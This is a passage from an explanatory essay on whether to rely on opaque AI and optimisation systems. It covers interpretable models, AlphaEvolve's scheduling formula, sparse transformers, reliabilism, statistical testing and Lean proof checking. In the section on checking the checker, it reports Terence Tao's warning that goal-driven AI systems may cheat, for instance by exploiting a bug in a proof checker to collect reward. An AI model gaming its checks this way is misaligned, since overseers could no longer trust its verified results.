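The harm a mistake could do matters too. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) counts handwriting recognition and online advertising as low-stakes uses where black boxes are acceptable. In high-stakes decisions, even one false alarm or missed case may be too many.

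### Three rules against 130 questions

Rudin also denies that black boxes are generally more accurate. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information, and its formula is a trade secret. Rudin compares it with a list that a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

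- If the person is a man aged 18–20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21–23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The two methods were about equally accurate. The short list also gives clerks fewer chances to make errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

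CORELS chooses the rule list with the lowest score, which is the share of training cases the list gets wrong plus λ × the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Suppose a courier wants to predict late deliveries. A list of three rules is wrong in 11.5% of cases and scores 0.115 + 0.03 = 0.145. A list of five rules is wrong in 10% and scores 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, so CORELS chooses the shorter list.

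COMPAS is weak evidence about the opacity of learned systems, though. As Rudin herself points out, experts designed it by hand, and it would probably be readable if the company published it. Her other cases are more relevant. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest in which entrants had to build a black box to predict loan defaults and then explain it. Interpretable models did just as well on FICO's data, and one by a team that included Rudin won a prize. In a project on failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped more, because it exposed errors in the data.

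### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

Rudin says such results occur because a data set often allows many different models that are about equally accurate. She calls these models the Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. She argues that a large and varied set probably contains a simple model.

The delivery formula that used both parcels and kilograms is a small example. Gradient descent reached odd pairs of parameters such as 3.8 and −0.4, but the company could use the readable pair, 3 and 0, without losing any accuracy on its own records.

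If a company tests a model on 1,000 deliveries and it predicts 90% of them correctly, chance alone can easily move that figure by a percentage point, so a simpler model that scores 89.5% may be just as good. When there are fewer records or the outcomes are noisier, more models are impossible to tell apart.

Rudin offers this as a theory, and it does not guarantee a simple model for any particular problem. It is most convincing for tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or the number of parcels. A single pixel in a photograph means little, so for images Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of its training pictures, such as the head of a particular sparrow, and adds up the similarities. Such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were based on. But people can follow only the last step. They can see which two heads the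 network matched, but not how its ordinary layers computed the similarity.

Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* that every problem has a minimum complexity, which is the complexity of the simplest model that reaches the accuracy people want. If that model is too complex for a person to follow, any readable model will be less accurate. Nobody can measure the minimum exactly, so failing to find a simple model does not prove that none exists. But for conversation or translation, nobody has found a short list of rules that performs nearly as well as a language model.

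Large searches have a different problem. As ORION showed, a readable method does not guarantee a short reason for each result.

### A coupon policy in one sentence

In *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (2025), Walter Zhang measured how much a shop would lose if it chose coupon recipients using a rule that a sales assistant could say aloud. His data come from an experiment in which an electronics retailer mailed a $10 coupon to a random half of 176,961 households before December 2003. The retailer had about 150 variables on each customer's past purchases.

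Zhang turned the variables into yes-or-no clauses, such as "spent a lot in spring", and joined them with "and", "or" or "xor" (one or the other, but not both). Even short sentences allow a huge number of combinations. With 150 clauses, or 300 including their negations, there are 300³ × 3² = 243 million sentences of three clauses. Zhang therefore used a greedy search:

1. Find the single clause that earns the most profit.
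2. Keep it, try every way of adding a second clause, and keep the best.
3. Do the same for the third clause.

This takes a few thousand trials, but it can miss pairs of clauses that are profitable only together. Finding a ten-clause sentence took about a minute, whereas Zhang estimated that trying every three-clause sentence would take more than three weeks.

Zhang could test a sentence without mailing new coupons. Because the original mailing was random, about half the customers had already received what the sentence would have given them, whether a coupon or nothing. Their average profit is an estimate of what the sentence would have earned. Zhang assumed a profit margin of 45% and postage of 37 cents, and tested the policies on a fifth of the customers, whom he had left out of the search.

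The resulting policy sends a coupon to customers who bought a lot at Christmas over the last two years and did not spend much in spring, or who spent little during last year's holiday promotion. These are its results beside some of the alternatives:

| Policy | Profit per customer | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained to pick recipients | $3.03 | $0.24 |
| Three-clause sentence | $2.80 | $0.27 |
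| Causal forest (many decision trees combined) | $2.78 | $0.26 |
| Coupons for everyone | $2.42 | $0.23 |

The sentence earned 23 cents less per customer than the network, a loss of 7.5%, but 38 cents more than sending everyone a coupon. The gap with the network is smaller than either standard error, so the true loss could be zero or well over 7.5%. The comparison also slightly favours the network, because Zhang picked it as the best of four black boxes using the same customers he used to report its profit.

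The two policies choose mostly different people. Of the 29,488 customers who would get a coupon under the network's policy, only 9,997, about a third, would also get one under the sentence. This fits Rudin's idea that very different models can do about equally well. It also means that the choice between two similarly profitable policies can determine whether a particular customer gets a coupon.

Zhang also tried making a readable policy by imitation. He trained a network first and then searched for the sentence that came closest to it in profit. That sentence earned $2.59, less than the $2.80 of the sentence found directly, which supports Rudin's advice to build a readable model from the start. Searching directly for profit avoids the risk of copying the network's mistakes. But the imitation was also at a disadvantage because Zhang used half of its training customers for the network and half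 for the sentence, whereas the direct search used them all.

Offering a coupon is a low-stakes decision, so we can't infer much from the 7.5% about parole or surgery. Zhang thinks the sentence did well because customers' responses to the coupon differed in fairly simple ways. He expects black boxes to do better when those differences are more complicated or when there are more data to learn them from.

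### What readability costs on a delivery round

In delivery planning, how much performance is lost depends on which readable rule replaces the network. The rule "always go to the nearest stop" is easy to follow, but on the two-stop round it takes 60 minutes instead of 40. On unfamiliar kinds of maps, however, many of the neural routing solvers that Ba and colleagues tested did worse than this rule, so replacing those solvers with it would not have made the results worse.

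Aydın and colleagues suggest building understandable plans from the start, for example by limiting the number of segments in a driver's route or by accepting a slightly worse plan that is easier to follow. They also propose measuring a plan against both the best possible one and the nearest explainable one. Suppose the best possible route takes 400 minutes, the best route that drivers would recognise takes 412, and the software's route takes 420. The usual optimality gap is 5%, but a recognisable route takes at least 3% longer than the best possible one, and the software's route is only about 2% longer than the best recognisable one. UPS accepted a similar trade-off when it made ORION keep customers near their usual place in the day's order.

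### Searching for a program

A computer can also search among whole programs instead of short sentences. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system described in the 2025 white paper *AlphaEvolve*, does this in a loop:

1. Engineers provide a description of the problem, a simple working program and an automatic way to score it.
2. Language models propose changes to the program's code.
3. The system runs each new version and records its score.
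4. Good and varied versions go into a database, and the language models see some of them when they propose the next changes.

The language models are opaque, but the finished program makes decisions without them. Anyone who reads code can follow how the program gets from its inputs to its output, even if nobody can explain why the search arrived at that program.

Google used an early version of AlphaEvolve on a problem much like loading vans. A program called Borg assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Each job needs some processor capacity and some memory, and a machine that runs out of one cannot use what it has left of the other. The old rule for ranking machines was already a piece of code, and AlphaEvolve evolved a new one from it:

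score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

Here *c* is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and *m* is the share of its free memory. Borg prefers the machine with the highest score, though it also considers other goals. For a job that needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory, three machines might compare like this:

| Free cores | Free memory | *c* | *m* | Score |
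|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |
| 4 | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| 4 | 8 GB | 0.5 | 1.0 | −4.0 |

The last machine scores worst because the job would fill its memory and leave two cores idle. The terms *m*/*c* and *c*/*m* penalise this imbalance, since their sum is smallest when the two shares are equal.

Google tested the formula in a simulator on recent workloads not used in the search, then introduced it in all its data centres. According to the white paper, it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. Google DeepMind (2025) said in May that the formula had been in use for more than a year. A bad score cannot put a job on an unsuitable machine, because Borg ranks only machines it has already found able to run the job.

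Google chose this code over deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error. The white paper says the code performed better and was superior in "interpretability, debuggability, predictability, and ease of deployment". So Google apparently lost nothing by choosing the readable method here. But the white paper gives no figure for the difference in performance, and the 0.7% does not measure it, so an outsider cannot judge how good the rejected network was.

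### Readable code and understood code

The scheduling formula is short enough for anyone with school algebra to check, but it is easy to misunderstand. In it, *c* and *m* are the shares that the job uses up, so among equally balanced machines the formula favors the emptiest. The published code calls them "residuals", which normally means what is left over, so a reader who trusted the name would think the formula favors machines the job almost fills. The formula also doesn't show why this works well for Google. The white paper describes it as tailored to the company's workloads and capacity, so another company would have to test it on its own jobs.

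Longer programs are harder to follow. AlphaEvolve also improved a program that looks for ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) with fewer multiplications. The program adjusts a set of numbers until they reproduce the correct product. AlphaEvolve increased the program's adjustable settings from two to 13 and added many new steps, most with a comment in plain English. According to one comment, a step "encourages exploration by randomly replacing values". But the program has already computed its attempt at the product by then, so the replaced values cannot affect how well the attempt matches. They affect only two penalties, one for numbers that are not close to whole or half numbers and one for large numbers.

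The step may still be useful, but its comment describes it poorly. Comments in machine-written code are post-hoc explanations and, like other such explanations, can be wrong. When the code is readable, a person can at least discover the error by following it line by line. An engineer would still have to remove the step and rerun the program to find out whether it helps.

People can also struggle to specify what the search should look for. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts using AlphaEvolve in mathematical research, who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring methods that would lead it to valid solutions. The study is about steering the search, so it does not show how well the experts understood the resulting programs. It does suggest that a search can produce a readable program that does well on a badly chosen score.

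### Networks with most of their connections removed

No readable program can yet compete with neural networks at language, so researchers have tried to make the networks easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. ARC's network of 432 parameters was so hard to follow because its connections were dense.

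The researchers then gave the models 20 simple tasks and looked for the smallest part of each model, or circuit, that could do each task. Circuits in the sparse models were on average about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the right mark, single or double. The whole circuit has nine connections and works in two steps:

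1. An early layer computes two numbers for each symbol. One is positive for any quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention layer uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where the model writes the matching mark.

The researchers tested their circuits by freezing neurons at their average values. The model could still do the task when they froze everything outside a circuit, but its performance collapsed when they froze only the circuit.

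A second circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the symbols so far. If two of the first 10 symbols are opening brackets, the average is 0.2. If the list continues to 40 symbols without another opening bracket, the average drops to 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 for a short list with one bracket in 10 symbols. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would make mistakes on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, so reading the sparse model also taught the researchers something about ordinary models.

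The trade-off is far worse than for Zhang's coupons. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. For a fixed total number of parameters, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. A larger model can recover some of the lost performance, but Gao and colleagues have had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. By comparison, Llama-3.1-8B, the model that adds on several circles, has about 8 billion parameters. The researchers expect that models trained this way will probably never match the most capable ones.

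Gao and colleagues also needed about a day of a researcher's time to explain each of three circuits in detail, and they had chosen those three because they looked simple. Some concepts were still spread over several neurons that also did other things. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested whether single weights could be explained and found that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights could, far more than in ordinary models.

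Because sparse models take so much computing power, Gao and colleagues also tried using one to interpret an ordinary model. They trained a sparse model alongside it, with simple translations between the two models' representations at every layer. In the sparse model, they found the number that distinguishes single from double quotation marks, changed it, and translated the change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single mark. A similar experiment on predicting whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

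## When is it reasonable to rely on a result that nobody can follow?

For many tasks, nobody has found a method that people can follow and that works as well as a neural network. Anyone who wants to use the network's results therefore needs another reason to trust them, and the obvious candidate is a record of good results.

Philosophers call the general idea reliabilism. In 1979 Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain the process. One of his illustrations is an espresso machine. A good cup from an unreliable machine is luck, but a reliable machine that makes a good cup today will probably make one tomorrow, even if the drinker doesn't know how the pump works.

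Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, apply this to computer simulations, which have far too many steps for a person to check. Under their "computational reliabilism", researchers are justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation produces trustworthy results most of the time. They add a demand that Goldman's theory lacks, which is that researchers who call a method reliable must give reasons for saying so. The reasons can come from four sources:

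- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program correctly computes its mathematical model, and validation checks the model against the world. A delivery company might check its planner's sums, then compare predicted arrival times with real ones.
- **Robustness.** Models built in different ways give the same result.
- **Track record.** The techniques have a history of successes and failures.
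- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge the assumptions and say what range of results is plausible. Durán and Formanek consider this source rather weak on its own.

Their example of robustness is a pair of simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people, and the other represented local populations linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although in the second 5–10% more of the population fell ill. This agreement is some evidence that the predicted timing is right. But both simulations used the same starting conditions, so a mistake in those could have made both wrong.

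Durán and Formanek also warn that a method with a good record in one domain may be unreliable in another. For example, some neural routing solvers do well on evenly scattered stops but badly on clustered ones.

Even in a single domain, high accuracy may not be enough. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) discusses a network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to sort more than 1,850 ID photos into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It had an AUC of 0.954, which measures how well it ranked cases, though Durán takes it to mean that 95% of its answers were right. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with random labels, its accuracy dropped to 48%, which suggests that the original result was not just memorisation. They also tried to allow for differences in lighting and clothing.

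Durán still counts the network as unreliable. He points out that Ptolemy's model of the heavens predicted the positions of planets well but was wrong about how they move. The label "criminal" also meant convicted or wanted, which depends partly on whom the police pursue, so even a perfect score would not show that faces reveal criminality. Requiring more than accurate predictions makes reliabilism more believable but harder to apply, because somebody has to know enough about the subject to judge whether the method could work.

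Whether it is reasonable to rely on a result also depends on who reads it. In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) describe a robot that explores dangerous buildings for the police. Its screen might show "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator may take this as certain, while someone who knows the software's limits will look again. Because the same display can lead to reliable beliefs in one person and unreliable ones in another, they conclude that reliability belongs to the person and the system together. They also conclude that most users and members of the public need independent certification because they cannot assess a system themselves.

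### Aspirin and asthma

Doctors have long relied on treatments without understanding why they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew its mechanism. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and how it works is still uncertain.

Some treatments have harmed people even though there was a good explanation of why they should work. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that this was false. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer. Researchers tested beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A in people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped the trial early because more of those taking the supplements developed cancer and died than in the comparison group.

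Some philosophers conclude that when knowledge of causes is this incomplete, doctors should choose the most accurate tool, even if nobody can follow its reasoning. A less accurate tool misses more diseases, and being able to follow its reasoning does not help the patients whose diseases it misses.

This is a good argument against banning opaque tools outright. But a company may retrain its model every month, whereas lithium doesn't change. High accuracy on past records is also weaker evidence than a trial of a treatment. A neural network trained on the records of pneumonia patients rated those with asthma as less likely to die than others. Asthma patients had died less often in those records because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the ratings to decide whom to admit might have sent home some of the patients in most danger.

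Defenders of opaque tools reply that the ratings were accurate for patients who received the usual care, and that nobody should use a tool for a decision it has not passed tests for. They are right, but someone has to notice when a decision differs from the use that was tested, and reading the model is one way to do that.

The accuracy of the doctor and the tool together matters most. Suppose an opaque tool is right in 93% of cases and the doctor cannot tell when it is wrong, while a readable tool is right in 90% but the doctor catches and corrects half of its mistakes. The doctor and the readable tool are then right in 95% of cases together. Whether explanations help people catch mistakes has to be tested by experiment.

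### Are people any easier to follow?

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) suspect that critics of opaque machines hold them to a higher standard than people, and attribute this to an unrealistic idea of how transparent people are. A loan officer, for example, may warm to a well-dressed applicant within seconds and later cite the applicant's income as the reason for approving the loan. The officer may sincerely believe this, as people often do not know their own motives. But the explanation is still post hoc, and may be no more faithful than a language model's account of how it added 36 and 59.

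Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people are opaque but thinks their opacity is safer than that of AI systems. Human minds evolved slowly and in similar surroundings, so people make mistakes in fairly stable and familiar ways. AI systems change quickly, and their data and goals differ widely. The routing networks AM and POMO are a small example of this, as they have nearly the same design but move around the map in opposite directions.

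Hill concludes that AI should meet a higher standard of transparency than people. His most dramatic example is an AI that turns the universe into paper clips, which no human decision-maker would do, but this example rests on disputed forecasts. His more ordinary example is that a learned model may discriminate in new ways that nobody thinks to look for. His argument justifies asking for more assurance, but transparency is only one way to provide it. If the worry is unfamiliar mistakes, wider testing or narrower use might sometimes work as well.

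People, unlike most machines, can also be held to the reasons they give. If a dispatcher says she sent the van past A because B had the earlier deadline, colleagues can ask what she would do if the deadlines were reversed, and hold her to her answer tomorrow. Her stated reason may not have caused today's decision, but it commits her to treating similar cases alike. A system's generated explanation constrains its later decisions only if someone has made the system follow it.

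Reasons also matter to the people a result affects. A driver who is given the hardest rounds needs to know what the system counts in her favour if she is to object or earn better rounds. Hearing that the system is 99% reliable doesn't help her do either. According to MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, a notice of a paper by the philosopher Seth Lazar, people must be able to know how power over them works and to challenge it, and opaque systems may make this impossible. *No right to an explanation* takes the opposite view, that in most cases people have no right to most kinds of explanation.

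A track record cannot settle this dispute, because an accurate system can still use grounds that the driver has good reason to reject, such as her age. Reliability is a far better answer when the choice is between two equally good routes and nobody has much at stake.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose a company tests a planner on 300 independent rounds and none fails. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%, and a higher failure rate would make it even lower. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For *n* rounds without a failure, the upper limit is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which is roughly 3/*n*.

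The 95% describes the test. A planner that fails in 1% or more of rounds would have less than a 5% chance of completing all 300 without a failure. This does not mean that this particular planner has a 95% chance of being good, which also depends on how many bad planners are on the market. A single failure in the 300 rounds would raise the limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%.

Whether 1% is low enough depends on what a failure costs. Schmidt and Blatt argue that the standard for calling a process reliable should rise with the moral stakes. If the planner saves £4 a round and each failure costs £200, it is worth using as long as fewer than 2% of rounds fail, so 300 clean trials are enough. If the van carries urgent medicines and a failure costs the equivalent of £40,000, the limit is one failure in 10,000 rounds. Showing that the planner stays below that limit takes about 30,000 clean trials,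 or two years' work for a depot with 40 rounds a day.

All this assumes the trials are independent, but forty rounds on the same day share the weather, the traffic and any mistake in that day's data. In the extreme case, where all of a day's rounds succeed or fail together, 320 clean rounds over eight days amount to eight trials, and the limit is 31%.

Future rounds also have to resemble the test rounds. A planner might fail on a quarter of snowy rounds and on no others. If 2% of rounds are snowy, its overall failure rate is 0.5%, and a test of 300 rounds will include about six in the snow. The planner has an 18% chance of completing all six without failing. In a January when half the rounds are snowy, it will fail on about one round in eight. The calculation behind the 1% limit was correct, but the limit applies only to the mix of weather in the test.

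A buyer should also ask how many versions the vendor tried. If 20 versions each have a true failure rate of 1% and each is tested on its own 300 rounds, there is a 63% chance that at least one will finish without a failure. The vendor can then advertise that version's perfect record. Testing the chosen version on new rounds removes the advantage of having tried many.

### A route with a guarantee

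Some results can be checked directly, and then it doesn't matter how they were produced. Suppose a planner returns a route of 104 km, and someone proves that no route through the same stops can be shorter than 100 km, a figure called a lower bound. The best route must then be between 100 and 104 km long, so the planner's route is at most 4% longer than the best. This is true whether the route came from a neural network, a dispatcher or a lucky guess.

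Proving a bound seems to require going through every possible route, but there are shortcuts. One is to give each place a number, chosen so that the numbers of any two places add up to no more than the distance between them. Here the depot gets 10, A gets 15, B gets 10 and C gets 15:

| Pair | Sum of numbers | Distance (km) |
|---|---|---|
| Depot and A | 25 | 26 |
| A and B | 25 | 26 |
| B and C | 25 | 26 |
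| C and depot | 25 | 26 |
| Depot and B | 20 | 33 |
| A and C | 30 | 40 |

A round trip arrives at each place once and leaves it once, so each place is at the end of two legs. Every leg is at least as long as the sum of the numbers at its ends, so the whole trip is at least 2 × (10 + 15 + 10 + 15) = 100 km, whatever the order of the stops. The route depot–A–B–C–depot is 104 km long. It is the shortest, since the other routes are each 125 km, but the bound alone guarantees only that it is at most 4% longer than the shortest route.

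With 120 stops and a depot, there are 7,260 pairs of locations to check instead of 10^198 routes. An opaque program can supply the numbers, because bad numbers would either fail the check or give a bound too low to be useful, but would not produce a false guarantee. This simple method often leaves a large gap between the bound and the best route, so serious solvers add further conditions to close it. Deadlines and multiple vans make good bounds harder to find, so a company may have an excellent route without being able to prove how good it is.

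A bound protects against failures that testing can miss. A solver that has passed hundreds of tests on evenly scattered stops may still produce a poor route the first time the stops are clustered. If the route is 141 km long and the bound is 100 km, the dispatcher has a warning before the van leaves and can try another method.

The guarantee covers only the objective and constraints that somebody wrote down. In the earlier two-stop example, both orders of visiting A and B have the same length, so a certificate for distance would approve even the one that reaches B 15 minutes late. The planner can add the deadline to the constraints, but some requirements will always be left out. ORION's first routes met every deadline, yet drivers could not use them, and a proof that they were the cheapest would not have helped. A certificate also depends on the accuracy of the map that supplied the distances.

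Many results have no certificate. For example, nobody can prove on Monday that a forecast of Friday's demand will be within 4% of actual demand.

### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematics has taken checking without understanding furthest, because its claims can be completely precise. A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. The most widely used is Lean, which, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, dates from 2013. A proof that the square of an odd number is odd goes roughly like this:

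1. A person writes the definition, that *n* is odd if *n* = 2*k* + 1 for some whole number *k*, and the theorem, that if *n* is odd, then so is *n* × *n*.
2. The proof replaces *n* with 2*k* + 1. What remains is to find a whole number *j* for which (2*k* + 1)² = 2*j* + 1.
3. The proof offers *j* = 2*k*² + 2*k*.
4. Lean multiplies out both sides, gets 4*k*² + 4*k* + 1 each time, and reports that nothing is left to prove.

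If the proof had used *j* = 2*k*², the right side would have been 4*k*² + 1, and Lean would have rejected it. The commands that carry out such steps can be long and clever, and an AI can write them. Running the commands produces a complete proof in Lean's basic logic, and a small program called the kernel checks that proof line by line, so users have to trust the kernel but not the commands or their author.

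In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked the Lean community to check a theorem whose proof he had struggled with for much of 2019 and still slightly doubted. A team led by Johan Commelin confirmed the proof with only minor corrections, and even simplified it, without fully understanding it. They could do this because Lean shows what remains to be proved at every point, so a person can work on one step without grasping the whole. Scholze did understand his own argument, however, so the case does not show that a proof can be relied on when nobody understands it.

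AI systems now write such proofs themselves. The Simons Foundation describes a case from early 2026 in which a 23-year-old used ChatGPT and Lean to settle Erdős Problem 1196, which had been open for 60 years. The computing took just over 80 minutes.

Most AI-written Lean code so far translates arguments that people already had. Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* describes how Gauss, a system from the start-up Math, Inc., translated two proofs by Maryna Viazovska and her colleagues about the densest way to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. For the 24-dimensional case, Gauss received only the paper and produced about 120,000 lines of code, though another count is over 200,000. The reception was muted, partly because volunteers had been working on the same translation and had intended some of it for a student's thesis.

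Without a checker, AI-written proofs are risky in a new way. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, says that bad mathematicians used to give themselves away by writing badly, but AI's wrong proofs look as convincing as its right ones. He thinks requiring AI to write in a formally verified language would, in principle, solve most of this problem.

### Who checks the checker?

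Some machine proofs are too long for anyone to read. Suppose someone wants to colour each whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824, and anyone with a computer can quickly check a colouring that works. The 2016 proof that no such colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,825 takes up about 200 terabytes.

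Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, see a crisis for mathematics in such proofs because people cannot inspect them and random samples cover too little to give any real confidence. But they also report that a computing cluster can replay and check the whole proof in about two days, so the doubt is about the checking program rather than the sampling.

Yu and Jia show that this doubt is reasonable. In the early 2010s a bug in the kernel of Coq, another proof assistant, briefly allowed it to certify false theorems, and in 1994 a flaw in Intel's Pentium chip caused errors in some divisions. But a kernel is small enough for specialists to examine, and Lean has several that different people wrote independently. An undetected mistake is unlikely in ordinary use because it would have to get past all of them, probably on different machines.

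Tao warns that AI systems with a goal "will cheat like crazy" to achieve it. So if training rewards a system whenever the kernel accepts a proof, the system may find a bug that no honest user would have stumbled on.

A mistake is more likely to be in the statement being proved. In Lean, the basic whole numbers start at 0, and a subtraction that would go below 0 gives 0. Suppose a planner uses these numbers to define the spare time at a stop as the deadline minus the arrival time, and wants a proof that it is never negative. If a van reaches B at minute 40 and the deadline was minute 25, the parcel is 15 minutes late, but the spare time is calculated as 25 − 40 = 0. The theorem therefore holds for every possible route, including those with late deliveries, and the kernel will accept a valid proof of it.

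The planner should have asked for a proof that the arrival time is no later than the deadline. Lean cannot detect this mistake because it has no record of what the planner meant, so a person has to read the statement and every definition it depends on. This is usually much less work than reading the proof, but in advanced mathematics the definitions can be long and difficult.

### A proof that nobody understands

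Mathematicians disagree about how much it would matter if nobody could follow a correct proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London is not worried. He told Live Science that some papers have 20 authors, each of whom understands one part, and that "nobody understands the whole thing". He also recalled that people were upset in 1976, when a proof that four colours are enough for any map relied on a computer to check thousands of cases that no one could go through by hand. A simpler proof was published in 1997, though it still needed a computer, and a machine-checked proof followed in 2005. The theorem is now in textbooks.

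Each part of the paper by Buzzard's 20 authors has somebody who understands it, can answer questions about it and can use the idea elsewhere, so the paper is not quite a precedent for a proof written entirely by AI. Marc Lackenby of Oxford accepts that a verified AI proof would prove its theorem, but wonders what the point would be if only a computer could understand it.

*The Purpose of Proofs* (2026), a post on a blog about computational complexity, asks whether a verified proof of P ≠ NP would be satisfying if you couldn't understand it. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some problems can't be solved quickly even though their solutions are easy to check. The post also doubts that formalising a proof adds anything besides certainty.

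Whether it is reasonable to rely on a proof nobody can follow probably depends on what people want the theorem for. Somebody who only needs to know whether to keep looking for a fast, exact method of planning routes could rely on an unreadable proof of P ≠ NP and stop. A mathematician who wanted to know why no such method exists, or to adapt the argument to another problem, would get very little from it. Passing Lean's check also doesn't show that a theorem is worth having. Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 is 35, as the mathematician Alex Kontorovich told the Simons Foundation.

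Yu and Jia describe an optimistic, "accelerationist" view that people will eventually draw new concepts from large collections of machine proofs and come to understand them, much as mathematicians used calculus for over a century before they put it on a rigorous footing. Grandmasters do seem to have learned something from AlphaZero's games, and the same may happen with some proofs, but perhaps not all. Logicians have shown that some theorems have no reasonably short proof within a given system of axioms, although a stronger system can sometimes allow a shorter one.

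## How do people respond to recommendations they cannot follow?

Most people who get a recommendation from a computer have no proof or lower bound to check it against. A stock planner sees a suggested number of handbags, or a warehouse worker sees a suggested box, and must decide whether to follow the suggestion.

Whether people act on a recommendation is separate from whether they trust the system that made it. *Increasing User Trust in Optimisation through Feedback and Interaction* (Liu, Marriott and colleagues, 2023) uses a common definition of trust as an attitude, the belief that a system will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, such as sending a van along the suggested route. A dispatcher who distrusts a route planner may use it anyway because 40 vans have to leave by seven. Another may trust it and still change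 today's route because she knows about a street market.

### Two depots with the same acceptance rate

Suppose two depots each receive 100 recommendations. Each one is a choice between two routes, and the software picks the better route 80 times.

| Recommendation | Depot A follows | Depot A rejects | Depot B follows | Depot B rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (80 cases) | 70 | 10 | 80 | 0 |
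| Wrong (20 cases) | 15 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

Over-reliance means following a wrong recommendation. Depot A follows 15 of 20 wrong recommendations (75%), and Depot B follows 5 of 20 (25%). Under-reliance means rejecting a correct recommendation. Depot A rejects 10 of 80 correct ones (12.5%), and Depot B rejects none.

Both depots accept 85 recommendations out of 100, but A ends up with the better route 75 times and B 95 times. Following the software every time would have led to the better route 80 times. The two depots would look the same in a study that reported only how often people accept advice.

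Over-reliance isn't always foolish either. A dispatcher who cannot tell good recommendations from bad ones does best by following them all, and her rate of over-reliance is then 100%. Jessica Hullman describes her work with Alex Kale and Jason Hartline in a post, *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024). They argue that researchers can blame poor decisions on bias only if participants had the information from which a rational person could work out the best choice. If participants aren't told how often the software is right, it is hard to say how often they should have followed it.

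Many researchers speak of *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice even when the algorithm does better than people. People also ignore advice for other reasons. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises 39 papers published in the journal Management Science in 2026, including one on an app that warned customers when their bank balance was about to fall below zero. Many customers did nothing, even though they had no reason to distrust the warning, and more of them responded when the messages were simpler.

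The special issue contains much of the recent experimental evidence, but submissions closed on 22 December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT launched. Most of the experiments in the issue therefore concern forecasts, rankings and suggested actions. People may respond differently to a language model that can produce arguments for its advice.

### Stocking shops at Tapestry

Tapestry, the company behind the handbag brands Coach and Kate Spade, employs allocators to decide how many of each product to send to each shop. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) describes a field experiment in which these allocators received recommendations from two kinds of model.

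Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* reports that for half of the decisions, the recommendation was a weighted average of sales in the previous three weeks. For the other half, it came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays. The allocators could follow the average but not the machine-learning model.

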